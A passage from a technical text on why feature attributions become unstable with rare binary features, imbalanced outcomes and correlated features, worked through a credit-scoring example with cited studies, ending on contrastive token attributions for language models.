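The variance of D's estimated attribution is 1/3 + 1/997, and almost all of it comes from the three borrowers who have D. The standard error is 0.58, compared with 0.06 for a binary feature that half the borrowers have. D's true attribution is 1, but its estimates range from −0.13 to 2.13 in 95% of repetitions and have the wrong sign in about 4%. C, whose true attribution is only 0.5, ranks above D in about 19% of repetitions.

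Adding loans reduces the standard error only if some of them have guarantees. Adding 10,000 loans without guarantees leaves it at 0.58. To match C's standard error of 0.03, the lender would need about 1,000 loans with guarantees, which would take about 334,000 loans in total at the same prevalence.

In *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result that also covers logistic regression. The error in a rare feature's coefficient shrinks with the square root of the number of "yes" cases, while the errors in the other coefficients shrink with the square root of the total number of cases. In one simulation, the dataset grew from 10,000 to a million cases while the expected number of "yes" cases stayed at 500. The variance of the rare feature's coefficient depended on the expected number of "yes" cases, not the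 size of the dataset. The theorem assumes that the number of "yes" cases grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee normally distributed estimates when there are only three such cases.

### Resampling three borrowers

A bootstrap sample of the 1,000 loans contains none of the three borrowers with guarantees with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Another 26% of samples contain only one of them, sometimes in several copies. Least squares then fits that borrower exactly, so D's coefficient includes all of the borrower's noise.

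A random half of the data contains none of the three guarantees in 12.5% of draws. With 80/20 splits, this happens in only 0.8% of training sets but in 51% of test sets, which then have no cases with a guarantee to explain.

If nobody in the sample has a guarantee, least squares can't estimate the guarantee coefficient. Depending on the software, the run may fail, drop the column or return a coefficient of zero. The spread depends on whether the analyst discards these runs or counts them as zeros, so the analyst should report how often such runs occurred.

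Even if every bootstrap sample included a borrower with a guarantee, there would still be only three such borrowers to draw from. If those three happen to have similar outcomes, the refits will agree closely, even if other guarantee holders would have had very different outcomes. With normally distributed noise, and leaving out bootstrap samples without a guarantee, the bootstrap standard deviation for D is between about 0.1 and 1.0 in 95% of datasets, while the true standard error is 0.58 in all of them. The formula is more reliable here because it estimates the noise from all 1,000 borrowers, although it assumes that guarantee holders' outcomes are as noisy as everyone else's.

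In classification, a rare feature may also never occur together with a rare class. If 20 of the 1,000 loans default and the guarantee has no effect on default, there is a 94% chance that none of the three guaranteed loans defaults. If none does, unpenalised logistic regression has no finite best coefficient for the guarantee, because a more extreme value always fits slightly better. This can happen in large datasets too. Dong and colleagues used a forest dataset with 581,012 observations, in which one group of soil types had 602 observations and no cases of the tree species they wanted to predict. They removed the group before fitting.

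### Penalties, trees and attributions of exactly zero

Penalised models usually shrink a rare feature much more than a common one. Ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies C's coefficient by 1,000/(1,000 + λ) and D's by 2.99/(2.99 + λ), where 2.99 is np(1 − p). A penalty of 10 lowers C's average attribution only from 0.50 to 0.495, but it cuts D's from 1 to 0.23 without making D's sign any more certain. D then ranks below C in 97% of repetitions, so the ranking is consistent but the reverse of the true one.

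This depends on how the analyst scales the columns. If the software first rescales every column to a standard deviation of 1, the same penalty multiplies both coefficients by 0.99, and D keeps its large, noisy attribution.

The lasso can remove D from the model. It shrinks the coefficient of an uncorrelated feature by λ divided by the feature's variance, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.003 and the squared error again divided by 2n, it lowers C's coefficient from 0.500 to 0.497. It shrinks D's coefficient by up to 1.0, which sets it to exactly zero in half of all repetitions.

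Decision trees choose the split that most reduces the error. If C is normally distributed, splitting at its median lowers the total squared error by about 159, whereas splitting on D lowers it by about 3. Earlier splits may also scatter the three guarantee holders over different branches, and many programs do not allow groups as small as three.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that individual trees built with three widely used boosting libraries use only some of the features. Under marginal removal, a feature's attribution is zero for any tree that doesn't use it. If no tree splits on the guarantee, its attribution is exactly zero even for the borrowers who have one.

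Over many refits, D's attributions can therefore form one cluster at exactly zero and another well away from it. The mean falls between the two and may not resemble the value from any single run. Reporting the share of zeros separately from the median and spread of the nonzero values is more informative.

In a linear score, the guarantee contributes nothing to the contrast between two borrowers who have the same value for it, whatever its weight. Because 99.4% of random pairs have the same value, a stability score averaged over random pairs would make the guarantee look almost perfectly stable. The analyst should calculate the stability score only from pairs whose values differ.

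### Why global importance hides rare features

In a linear model with marginal removal and the whole dataset as reference, the guarantee's attribution is w(1 − p) for a borrower who has one and −wp for a borrower who doesn't. Averaging the absolute values over all borrowers gives

p × |w|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |w|p = 2|w|p(1 − p).

The table shows what this means for a feature with a coefficient of 1.

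| Prevalence | Attribution if "yes" | Attribution if "no" | Global importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.900 | −0.100 | 0.180 |
| 1% | 0.990 | −0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.3% | 0.997 | −0.003 | 0.006 |

If C is normally distributed, its global importance is about 0.40, roughly 67 times that of the guarantee. But the guarantee contributes about 1 point for the three borrowers who have one, more than twice what C typically contributes. An analyst who keeps only the features with the highest global importance would drop the guarantee.

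The global ranking also hides how unstable the guarantee feature's attribution is. Even if the feature's estimated coefficient varies between −0.13 and 2.13, its global importance never exceeds 0.013, so it ranks last in practically every refit. Its rank is therefore the most stable in the example, although its attribution is the least certain. For a rare feature, it is more useful to report the mean absolute attribution among the cases that have it, along with the number of those cases.

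### Dependence that a correlation screen misses

Two binary features with very different prevalences can't be strongly correlated. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 borrowers have a guarantee, 300 own a home, and all 10 guarantee holders are homeowners. The correlation between a rarer feature with prevalence p and a commoner one with prevalence q is highest when the rarer one never occurs without the other. It is then

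r = √(p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))),

or only 0.15 in this case. The survey of 77 datasets by Caraker and colleagues checked pairs with an absolute correlation above 0.5, so it would have skipped this one. At 30% homeownership, the guarantee would need a prevalence of about 10% to reach that threshold.

Ignoring the pair does little harm in least squares, because a correlation of 0.15 raises the standard error by only about 1%. Ignoring it matters more in models with interactions, because nobody in the data has a guarantee without owning a home. Suppose the average score is 0 for borrowers with neither, 1 for homeowners without a guarantee and 2 for borrowers with both. The three models below all reproduce these averages, but they divide the 2 points differently when comparing a borrower who has both with one who has neither.

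| Model | Score for a guarantee without a home | Attribution for guarantee | Attribution for home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tree that splits on home first | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tree that splits on guarantee first | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Counting the borrowers in each of the four combinations shows which one is empty, so it is a better screen for rare features than the correlation. A few cases can also change the correlation between two rare features substantially. If two features have three "yes" cases each, the correlation is 0.67 when they share two of those cases and 0.33 when they share one.

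Pairwise correlations can also be weak when columns are exactly dependent. If job type has ten equally common categories and one column for each, the correlation between any two columns is only −0.11, but any nine columns determine the tenth.

### Coding and merging categories

Many sparse binary features come from categorical ones. One-hot coding turns a feature such as job type into a yes-or-no column for every category, and dummy coding does the same but leaves one category out. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that, with one-hot coding, a non-smoker's explanation can credit the same fact twice, once for "smoker = no" being 1 and again for "smoker = yes" being 0.

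Analysts often add up the Shapley values of the columns that encode a categorical feature to get a value for the feature itself. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2022) shows that under conditional removal this sum generally differs from the feature's Shapley value. Including or removing all the columns together, as a single feature, gives the correct value.

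With a single foil, the sum of the columns' attributions can also differ from the attribution of the original feature, as the totals of correlated groups did. Suppose a rule gives one point to employees with a steady income, and we compare an applicant who gets the point with a self-employed foil who has no steady income. If job type is one feature, income and job type get 1/2 each. If "employee" and "self-employed" are separate columns, the calculation also evaluates the model on people who are both or neither. If the model gives them 0 points, income and the two job columns get 1/3 each. The total for job type rises to 2/3, although every real applicant has the same score as before.

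In a simulation with a three-way category and three numerical features, Amoukou and colleagues found that attributions could change sign between one-hot and dummy coding. Resampling with a fixed coding can't detect this, because every run uses the same columns.

Merging rare categories gives the model more cases per column but changes what the feature means. Hwang, Bell and colleagues trained boosted trees on US census data to predict who has public health insurance. Putting White and Black people into one category and everyone else into another brought the importance of race close to zero, while about 98% of the explanations still matched the originally predicted outcome. The paper describes the model both as fixed and as trained on the merged data, so it isn't clear whether merging changed the model or only its explanation. Either way, a merged category can't show a difference between the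 groups inside it, so an auditor needs the original categories and their counts.

Merging categories doesn't always eliminate rare ones. In the forest data, Dong and colleagues combined 40 soil types into 11 groups, and the smallest group had only 284 of the 581,012 observations.

### When the outcome is rare

A rare feature mainly makes its own coefficient uncertain, whereas a rare outcome affects every feature. In logistic regression with weak effects, the coefficient of a standardised, uncorrelated feature has a standard error of about

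1 / √(nπ(1 − π)),

where π is the share of cases with the rarer outcome. With 1,000 loans this is 0.06 if half of them default and 0.23 if only 20 do.

Caraker and colleagues used simulated data to test the effect of class imbalance. The data had two groups of five features, correlated at 0.8 within each group. They trained 30 models at each class ratio and compared the 20 within-group feature pairs. They report the share of model pairs that disagree, and the third column shows this share converted to a flip rate.

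| Class ratio | Highest share of model pairs that disagree | Highest flip rate | Unstable feature pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.480 | 0.37 | 7 of 20 |
| 1:3 | 0.517 | 0.50 | 19 of 20 |
| 1:5 | 0.517 | 0.50 | 20 of 20 |
| 1:10 | 0.517 | 0.50 | 20 of 20 |
| 1:20 | 0.517 | 0.50 | 20 of 20 |

Instability clearly increased, but the count of unstable pairs is a poor measure of how much. If the paper used its usual threshold of 10% here, two of the 30 models disagreeing with the rest was enough to make a pair unstable. The count had also reached its maximum by 1:5, so it can't be used to tell whether instability is any worse at 1:20. The jump from 7 to 19 pairs is surprisingly large for a change from 1:1 to 1:3, which would raise the standard error in the formula above by only 15%. Part of the jump could be chance, since there were no repeated datasets at each ratio.

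In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) tested the stability of model explanations on four public credit datasets. From each, they drew training sets of equal size with default rates from 1% to 30%. At each rate they refitted the models 25 times and explained the same 300 test cases. The models were logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, each in an ordinary version and a cost-sensitive one that weights errors by the money at stake.

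The coefficient of variation of both SHAP and LIME attributions generally rose as defaults became rarer, most sharply below a default rate of 5%, and was higher for the cost-sensitive models at every rate. However, in the largest dataset, where 6.7% of borrowers had defaulted, attributions also became less stable when the default rate rose to 25% or more. In two datasets, disagreement between SHAP rankings did not rise steadily with imbalance.

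The design probably exaggerates the effect of imbalance. At a default rate of 30%, each training set included every available default, so all 25 refits shared the same defaults. At 1%, each training set included only a thirtieth of them, and any two refits had few in common. The coefficient of variation may exaggerate the effect further, because it divides by the mean, and attributions of predicted risk can shrink towards zero when defaults are very rare.

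The difference between ordinary and cost-sensitive models is more convincing, because both went through the same procedure. Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that the costs blur the relation between features and defaults. Weighting also reduces the amount of usable data. If one of 20 defaults has ten times the weight of each of the others, the 20 together carry about as much information as seven equally weighted defaults.

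Other work keeps the model fixed and changes its inputs. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict frost damage in Poland, which occurred in 1% of cases. For each frost case, they created 100 similar cases by moving it slightly towards typical real cases, dropped any that changed the predicted class, and compared the feature rankings.

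| Method | Average rank correlation with similar cases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble of the other three | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Layerwise relevance propagation | 0.77 | 0.16 |

Adding random noise to the inputs, instead of moving them towards real cases, reduced agreement more for frost than for ordinary days. A test that creates unrealistic neighbours can therefore make a rare class look especially unstable. High agreement also doesn't mean that the network predicts frost well. Its F1 score for frost in the test data was only 0.51, on a measure that combines missed events and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

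### Balancing the reference or the training data

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, balanced the reference set without changing the model. Their network predicted deaths among intensive care patients, 8.8% of whom died. They compared a reference set that had the same death rate to one in which half the patients had died. They then also balanced the set of patients whose predictions they explained.

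Several features changed rank, though the most important ones, such as age and blood urea nitrogen, hardly moved. The team had marked 14 attributions that broke the general pattern, for example an older patient whose age appeared to lower the risk. Balancing the reference removed 11 of them, and balancing the explained patients removed two more. The team also retrained the network with only the top-ranked features. With three features, its AUC rose from 0.733 to 0.747, where AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. With nine features, the AUC did not change.

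These results show that the choice of reference affects the attributions, but not that a balanced reference makes them more accurate. An attribution that breaks the pattern may reflect a real interaction between features. A balanced reference also changes the question, because it compares each patient with a group in which half the patients died. Liu and colleagues explained a single trained network, so the study doesn't show whether balancing makes attributions more stable across refits.

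Balancing the training data also changes the model. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* that SMOTE affected both predictive performance and the stability of explanations in three business datasets. They measured stability by adding small amounts of noise to the inputs of trained models. SMOTE needs care with sparse binary features because its basic version creates cases by interpolation, which can give a borrower a value of 0.4 for a feature that records whether a loan has a guarantee.

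For a correctly specified logistic regression, randomly sampling more defaults or fewer non-defaults changes only the intercept. The intercept cancels when we compare two applicants' log-odds, so the contrast still measures the same difference. It doesn't cancel on the probability scale, so attributions on that scale describe a population with an artificial default rate.

### Remedies and what they estimate

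Stratified resampling redraws the three guarantee holders and the other 997 borrowers separately, so every sample contains exactly three guarantees. The resulting spread shows how the attribution might change with three other guarantee holders, but not with a different number of them. It is also too small on average, about 0.47 instead of 0.58, because the bootstrap measures variation around the average of the three borrowers it resamples. Multiplying by √(3/2) corrects the average but doesn't make the estimate from any one dataset reliable.

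Rarity-adaptive sampling is for datasets too large to fit in full. If a feature is "yes" in 0.1% of 100,000 cases, at least 36% of uniform samples of 1,000 contain no "yes" case. The balanced design of Dong and colleagues is more likely to select cases with rare features. With one feature of prevalence p, a "yes" case gets (1 − p)/p times the weight of a "no" case, or 332 times for the guarantee. In a simulation with two features at 1% prevalence, balanced samples of about 3,000 cases contained an average of 967 "yes" cases for the first feature, compared with 30 in uniform samples.

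Weighting each sampled case by the inverse of its selection probability keeps the target the same as in the full data. Without weights, a misspecified model describes the enriched sample rather than the full data. The reference set needs weights too. If 30% of an unweighted reference set have a guarantee, a holder's attribution falls from 0.997 to 0.70 times the coefficient. Enriched sampling can't create new "yes" cases, so it doesn't help a lender with only three guarantees in its data.

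If the outcome is rare as well as the features, the sampling has to protect both. Dong and colleagues tested this on a registry of 47.9 million eye patients, 0.086% of whom had thyroid eye disease. Sampling designs that protected only the rare features or only the rare outcome had much larger errors than the best designs that protected both.

Shrinkage reduces noise but adds some bias. For D, a ridge penalty of 1 lowers the typical error from 0.58 to 0.50, but a penalty of 10 raises it to 0.78, because the true effect is large and the penalty removes most of it. The resulting attributions describe a model that keeps effects small unless the data support larger ones. A lender that uses such a model can report its attributions as they are, but shouldn't present a small attribution as evidence that a guarantee matters little.

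Merging features replaces the effect of one feature with an average over several. Suppose the lender combines its three guarantees (true effect 1) and 27 co-signed loans (true effect 0.2) into one feature, "third-party support". The standard error drops to 0.19, but the coefficient now estimates 0.28, far below the effect of a guarantee.

A minimum count for reporting withholds estimates based on too few cases without changing any estimate. No single minimum suits every feature, because smaller effects need more cases. With k "yes" cases the standard error is about s/√k, so getting the sign of an effect w right in 97.5% of samples takes about 3.84s²/w² cases. With the noise in the running example, that is 4 cases for an effect of 1, 16 for an effect of 0.5 and about 96 for an effect of 0.2.

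Such a rule makes sense for general claims about borrowers, but in a notice to a refused applicant it could hide a principal reason for the decision, because the model in use scored the guarantee regardless of how few cases it learned from. The lender can give the guarantee's attribution in that model and note in its own records that the coefficient is based on three borrowers, how many refits set it to zero, and how much it varied across the other refits.

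## Telling the causes of instability apart

We know why the guarantee's attribution is unstable because we built the example. An analyst with real data has only a set of stored attributions that disagree, and has to infer the cause from them before choosing a remedy.

| Cause | Signs across runs | Confirming test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer noise | Attributions vary although the model, case and foil stay fixed | Use four times as many explainer samples and see whether the standard deviation halves | The spread stays the same |
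| Poor fit | Predictions vary for ordinary cases, and most attributions vary with them | Shuffle the outcomes, refit, and see whether attributions are about as large as before | The real attributions are far larger |
| Correlated partner | Two attributions move in opposite directions while their total holds steady | Refit without the partner, or attribute the pair jointly | The other feature keeps its value and spread, or the total is as noisy as its parts |
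| Rare feature | The spread follows the number of "yes" cases, and some runs give exactly zero | Keep every "yes" case and drop half of the others | The spread grows as much as it does for common features |
| Near tie | Ranks change but the values barely move | Compare the gap between the two features with the spread of their difference | The gap is several times the spread |

### The order of the checks

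1. Rerun the explainer on one fitted model, changing only its random samples.
2. Refit the model and compare its predictions, both for the case in question and for ordinary cases.
3. Look for pairs of attributions that move in opposite directions across the refits.
4. Count the "yes" cases of each binary feature and the runs in which its attribution is exactly zero.
5. Check whether any remaining changes in rank involve features with almost equal attributions.

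The first cause to check is explainer noise, because it can look like an effect of correlated features. For a fixed model, the attributions must add up to the same total in every run, so when sampling error raises one, others must fall. Caraker and colleagues prove that if m features share a fixed total and have equally large errors, any two errors have a correlation of −1/(m − 1). That is −0.33 for four features and −1 for two, even if the features are unrelated in the data. Refitting the model doesn't impose this pattern, because the prediction changes too, and the total changes with it.

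*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) reports that the variance of Kernel SHAP's estimates is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and suggests stopping when the largest standard deviation is below about 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for conditional Shapley values, applies a similar rule to many cases by taking the median across them, so up to half of the cases may still miss the target. Neither rule guarantees a reliable ranking of features. For example, if attributions range from 0 to 1 and two features have attributions of 0.503 and 0.500, a standard deviation of 0.01 meets the first rule, but the two features would swap places in about 42% of runs if their errors are independent.

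On the tumour data, using 200 reference cases instead of 50 cut the number of feature pairs that flipped on a fixed network from 47 to 18, as expected of explainer noise. Worst perimeter and worst area never swapped on the fixed network with either 50 or 200 reference cases. They did swap in 40% of the separately trained networks, so using more reference cases would not have prevented this.

A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but on their loan delinquency data, explanations from several types of model varied more for confident ones. They suggest this happens when the attributions are all small and so nearly tied, which lets slight changes reorder them.

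Missing data can make a group of correlated features look less stable than it is. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with features correlated at 0.9, deleting 10% of the entries at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 of 20 to all 20.

Sometimes only a few cases have unstable attributions. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) hold the model fixed, generate realistic cases close to the original, and record how far each attribution shifts. They also report how close the case is to the decision boundary and whether it is an outlier. With the model fixed, a large shift comes from the model's shape around that case, so more training runs won't help explain it.

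### Shortcuts that can mislead

A correlation matrix shows which pairs of features to check, but not which are unstable. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 credit applicants and trained 25 models. Income and the debt ratio, correlated at 0.99, swapped places in 8% of models, while income and credit score never swapped despite a correlation of 0.98.

They also propose a screen that needs only one boosted tree model. It compares how many trees split on each of two correlated features and flags the pair if the counts are close. On the tumour data, 46 of the 49 flagged pairs were unstable, but the screen missed 73% of the unstable pairs. The proposed workflow nevertheless treats a single model's attributions as reliable if the screen flags nothing, which isn't justified when the screen misses so many unstable pairs.

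The Feature Stability Index, from the paper on first-mover bias, divides the spread of a feature's SHAP values across models by the feature's average importance. The index mostly tracks importance, although the paper presents a plot of the index against importance as a way to detect correlated features without computing correlations. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the index averaged 0.42 for features with a real effect and 1.64 for features with none. With no correlation, features without an effect still averaged 0.91.

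The plot also puts worst area and worst perimeter among the "robust drivers", although their order is close to arbitrary. Both features are consistently important, but an index calculated for one feature at a time can't show that their order keeps changing.

### Removing features and refitting

Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, build on a score called the Normalized Movement Rate, which turns refitting without a feature into a measure of stability:

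1. Train a model and rank its features by SHAP.
2. Remove the top feature, retrain, and rank the rest again.
3. Add up how many places the remaining features moved, and divide by the largest movement possible.
4. Repeat until two features are left, then average the results.

A score of 0 means the order never changed, and a score near 1 means lower-ranked features repeatedly overtake higher-ranked ones when the top feature is removed, as a feature redundant with the removed one would.

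The team trained five types of model to predict sex from nine heart measurements in 2,000 people. All five were about 84% accurate, but their scores ranged from 0.14 for a random forest to 0.58 for a support vector machine. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from 0.231 to 0.445 for four models of airline passengers' satisfaction. Both papers consider the model with the lowest score to have the most robust ranking.

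Retraining can reorder features even when none has been removed, so an analyst should first measure how much the rankings change between refits on the same features. A low score on a test of sensitivity to feature removal can mean that a model spreads credit across so many features that removing one changes little. On the tumour data, Caraker and colleagues found that a random forest's rankings were very stable, but its attributions scored only 0.005 on such a test, compared with 0.143 for their averaging method.

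The score also depends on where C ranks relative to A and B, as the running example shows. Suppose the lender's fit gives attributions of 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.50 for C and 1.00 for D. Removing D leaves the order of the others unchanged. Removing A next raises B to 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.97, which puts it above C. One of the two refits therefore shows the largest possible movement, and the score is 0.5. But if A and B both rank above C, or both below it, nothing moves and the score is 0. This happens in roughly a fifth of samples in which D ranks first, even though the correlation between A and B is the same. The change in B's attribution is therefore a better sign of correlation than the change in its rank.

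Salih and colleagues also use the refits to produce a new ranking. In each round they divide a feature's position by the number of features left. They add up these values until the feature is removed, and rank features with the lowest totals first. On the heart data, the new ranking agreed better than SHAP's with a ranking by the size of the difference between the sexes (Kendall correlation 0.61 versus 0.38). That benchmark is calculated for each measurement separately, so a ranking can match it by tracking association with the outcome, whether or not the model uses the measurement.

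The new ranking doesn't solve the lender's problem either. The totals are 0.25 for D, 0.83 for A, 2.42 for C and 2.50 for B, which is the same order as before. In a sample where A had 0.40 and B had 0.60, B would rank second and A last.

### The running example, diagnosed

The table shows the lender's attributions and their standard errors, first with all the data and then in two of the confirming tests.

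| Quantity | Attribution | Standard error | Standard error without A | Standard error with 500 loans, including all 3 guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | – | 0.14 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| A + B | 1.00 | 0.03 | – | 0.05 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Whole contrast | 2.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Explainer noise cannot be causing the instability. The model is linear and the foil is a single case, so the attributions are exact and rerunning the explainer gives the same values.

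The difference between the two applicants' scores has a standard error of 0.58, and 99% of its variance comes from D. If neither applicant had a guarantee, the difference would be 1.50 with a standard error of 0.05. Shuffling the outcomes confirms that the model has learned a real relationship between the common features and the outcomes. After shuffling, the attributions centre on zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 for C and for the total of A and B, far below the 0.50 and 1.00 obtained with the unshuffled outcomes. For D, the standard deviation is 0.86, so an attribution of 1.00 could easily arise by chance.

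A and B show the signs of a correlated pair. Their errors have a correlation of −0.95, and the variance of their total is 5% of the sum of their separate variances, compared with 100% if the errors were independent. When the lender drops A, B's attribution rises from 0.40 to 0.97 and its standard error falls from 0.10 to 0.03. If neither had changed, A could not have been B's correlated partner.

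The lender can also test the procedure by adding a noisy copy of C that has a correlation of 0.95 with the original. The copy needs some noise because least squares has no unique solution with an exact duplicate. C's standard error should rise to 0.10, while the standard error of the total for C and its copy should stay at 0.03. If the procedure shows no exchange between C and its copy, it can't detect exchanges, so finding none between other features is weak evidence that they are absent.

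C often changes rank, but only because other features move past it. Its own attribution hardly varies, so there is nothing to repair.

Dropping A leaves D's standard error at 0.58, so D has no correlated partner. Discarding half of the loans but keeping all three guarantees raises the standard errors of A, B and C by 41% and D's by less than 1%. The number of guarantees is therefore the limiting factor for D, which a 41% rise in its standard error would have ruled out.

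Yan and Bien (2018), in *Rare Feature Selection in High Dimensions*, prove that the least-squares estimate of a binary feature's coefficient does not converge to the true value if the number of "yes" cases stays fixed as the dataset grows. With three "yes" cases and the noise in this example, their bound gives at least a 39% chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.5.

A control experiment supports the same conclusion without a theorem. The lender adds a column that is "yes" for three randomly chosen borrowers, refits the model, and repeats this many times. About 8% of the time, the meaningless column gets an attribution at least as large as D's in magnitude. If these attributions had rarely exceeded 0.1 in magnitude, rarity alone would not explain D's spread.

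Removing the guarantee holders one at a time shows how much the average difference between them and other borrowers depends on each holder. Suppose that, after allowing for the other features, the three holders' outcomes are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7 above those of borrowers without a guarantee. The average difference is 1.0, but it falls to 0.65 without the third holder and rises to 1.3 without the first.

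D therefore has the largest attribution of any single feature and by far the least reliable one. The lender's analyst could report:

"This applicant scored 2.50 higher than the foil. Income and savings together account for 1.00 of the difference (standard error 0.03), and the length of the credit record accounts for 0.50 (standard error 0.03). The model in use gives 0.60 to income and 0.40 to savings, but savings ranked first in 16% of bootstrap refits, so the data do not establish their order. The guarantee accounts for 1.00, the largest single attribution, with a standard error of 0.58 and a 95% interval from −0.13 to 2.13. Only three of the 1,000 loans had a guarantee, and about 5% of bootstrap samples contained none. The model did add to the score for the guarantee, but the data do not establish how much guarantees matter, or even that they help. The standard errors assume a linear model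 and equally noisy outcomes for all borrowers. The foil and the set of features stayed the same throughout."

### When two causes act together

Two rare features can also be correlated. Suppose three borrowers have a guarantee and three have a co-signer, including two who have both. Then only four borrowers provide any information about either feature.

| Quantity | Standard error with two borrowers in common | Standard error with none in common |
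|---|---|---|
| Guarantee or co-signer alone | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Total of the two | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Difference between the two | 1.41 | 0.82 |

The errors in the two attributions have a correlation of −0.67, so when one feature gets too much credit, the other tends to get too little. But their total is also unstable, which is due to rarity rather than correlation. Dropping the co-signer column reduces the guarantee's standard error only from 0.77 to 0.58, whereas dropping A reduced B's to 0.03. If dropping a correlated feature removes only part of the spread, that suggests a second cause, and the analyst should also test for rarity.

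Bootstrap samples also fail more often here. About 20% contain too few kinds of these four borrowers to estimate both coefficients, compared with 5% for one feature with three "yes" cases. Dong and colleagues likewise find that the risk of losing a coefficient grows with the number of rare features.

If both kinds of support have the same effect, adding the two columns together helps, and the shared coefficient has a standard error of 0.32. Yan and Bien give an extreme example in which every feature is "yes" in a single case. The lasso then finds the right features and signs with a probability of at most about 37% in large samples, whatever its penalty, but it almost always succeeds if the features are first merged correctly. Their proof assumes the correct groups are known. For hotel reviews, they instead used a separate body of text to group adjectives by similarity of meaning. A lender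 would similarly need a reason from outside its four cases to treat a guarantee and a co-signer as equivalent.

### Two errors of judgement

Removing a feature can shift its attribution to a correlated feature even when the explanation method works correctly. In the running example, B's attribution more than doubles when the lender drops A, and both values are correct because the second model relies on B for what the first took from both features. Such a shift is easy to mistake for a failure of the method. In a catalogue of explanation measures from DFKI, a German AI research centre, a large shift in ranking after a feature's removal counts as a sign that the attribution method lacks robustness and may not reflect the model's reasons.

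Such an exchange is harmless if people use only the group's total and that total is steady. It matters if an applicant is told that one of the two features was a reason, or if the features differ in an important way, such as when one is a protected characteristic.

The opposite error is to trust a ranking because it is stable under one kind of resampling. Caraker and colleagues report that when boosted trees use all the rows and columns at every step, 50 models that differ only in their seeds give identical rankings. But when they fixed the seed and trained each of 50 models on a different 80% of the tumour data, 45 of the 435 pairs of features had a flip rate above 10%. Like any test with 80/20 splits, this probably understates the effect of new patients.

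Changing only the data can be just as misleading. In the first-mover paper, Caraker and colleagues paired each of seven simulated datasets with each of seven model seeds and explained the best of several tuned models for each pair. The data accounted for 38% of the variance in feature importance and the choice of model for 41%, with the rest due to their interaction and noise. Varying only one of them would have missed much of the instability.

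## Contrastive attributions to the input of a language model

A lender can refit a credit model hundreds of times in an afternoon, but almost nobody can retrain a large language model just to check an explanation, so an analyst has to test stability in other ways. The features are also different, since a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a choice of the next token.

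### One token rather than another

At each step, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, usually many thousands of them. Naming a foil reduces the question of why the model chose a token to a question about one number, the logit of the chosen token minus the logit of the foil. As with classes, this difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a difference of 1 means the chosen token is about 2.7 times as likely as the foil.

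*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, without commas. A small model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. A contrastive attribution with "and" as the foil scores how far each earlier token pushed the model towards the comma or towards "and".

In 2022, Yin and Neubig published contrastive versions of three existing attribution methods. Below, z_t is the logit of the chosen token, z_f is the logit of the foil, and xᵢ is the embedding of input token i, the list of numbers that represents that token inside the model.

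| Method | Contrastive score of token i |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Size of the gradient of z_t − z_f with respect to xᵢ |
| Gradient × input | Dot product of that gradient and xᵢ |
| Erasure | Drop in z_t − z_f after setting xᵢ to zero |

Suppose erasing the word "commas" from the prompt raises the comma's logit from 12 to 14 and that of "and" from 10 to 10.5. The gap grows from 2 to 3.5, so "commas" gets a score of −1.5, meaning its presence lowered the comma's logit relative to that of "and". The gradient norm can't show this because it is never negative.

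*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) also makes Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients contrastive, but it rescales the scores for the chosen token and the scores for the foil to Euclidean norm 1 before subtracting. This breaks the rule that the attribution of a difference is the difference of the attributions. If two input tokens score 4 and 3 for the chosen token and 0.8 and 0.6 for the foil, the contrastive scores should be 3.2 and 2.4. After rescaling, both sets of scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the contrastive scores are zero.

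### Relevance propagation on real failures

Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit gap and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. If a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the two inputs get w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which are also their Shapley values with a reference of zeros.

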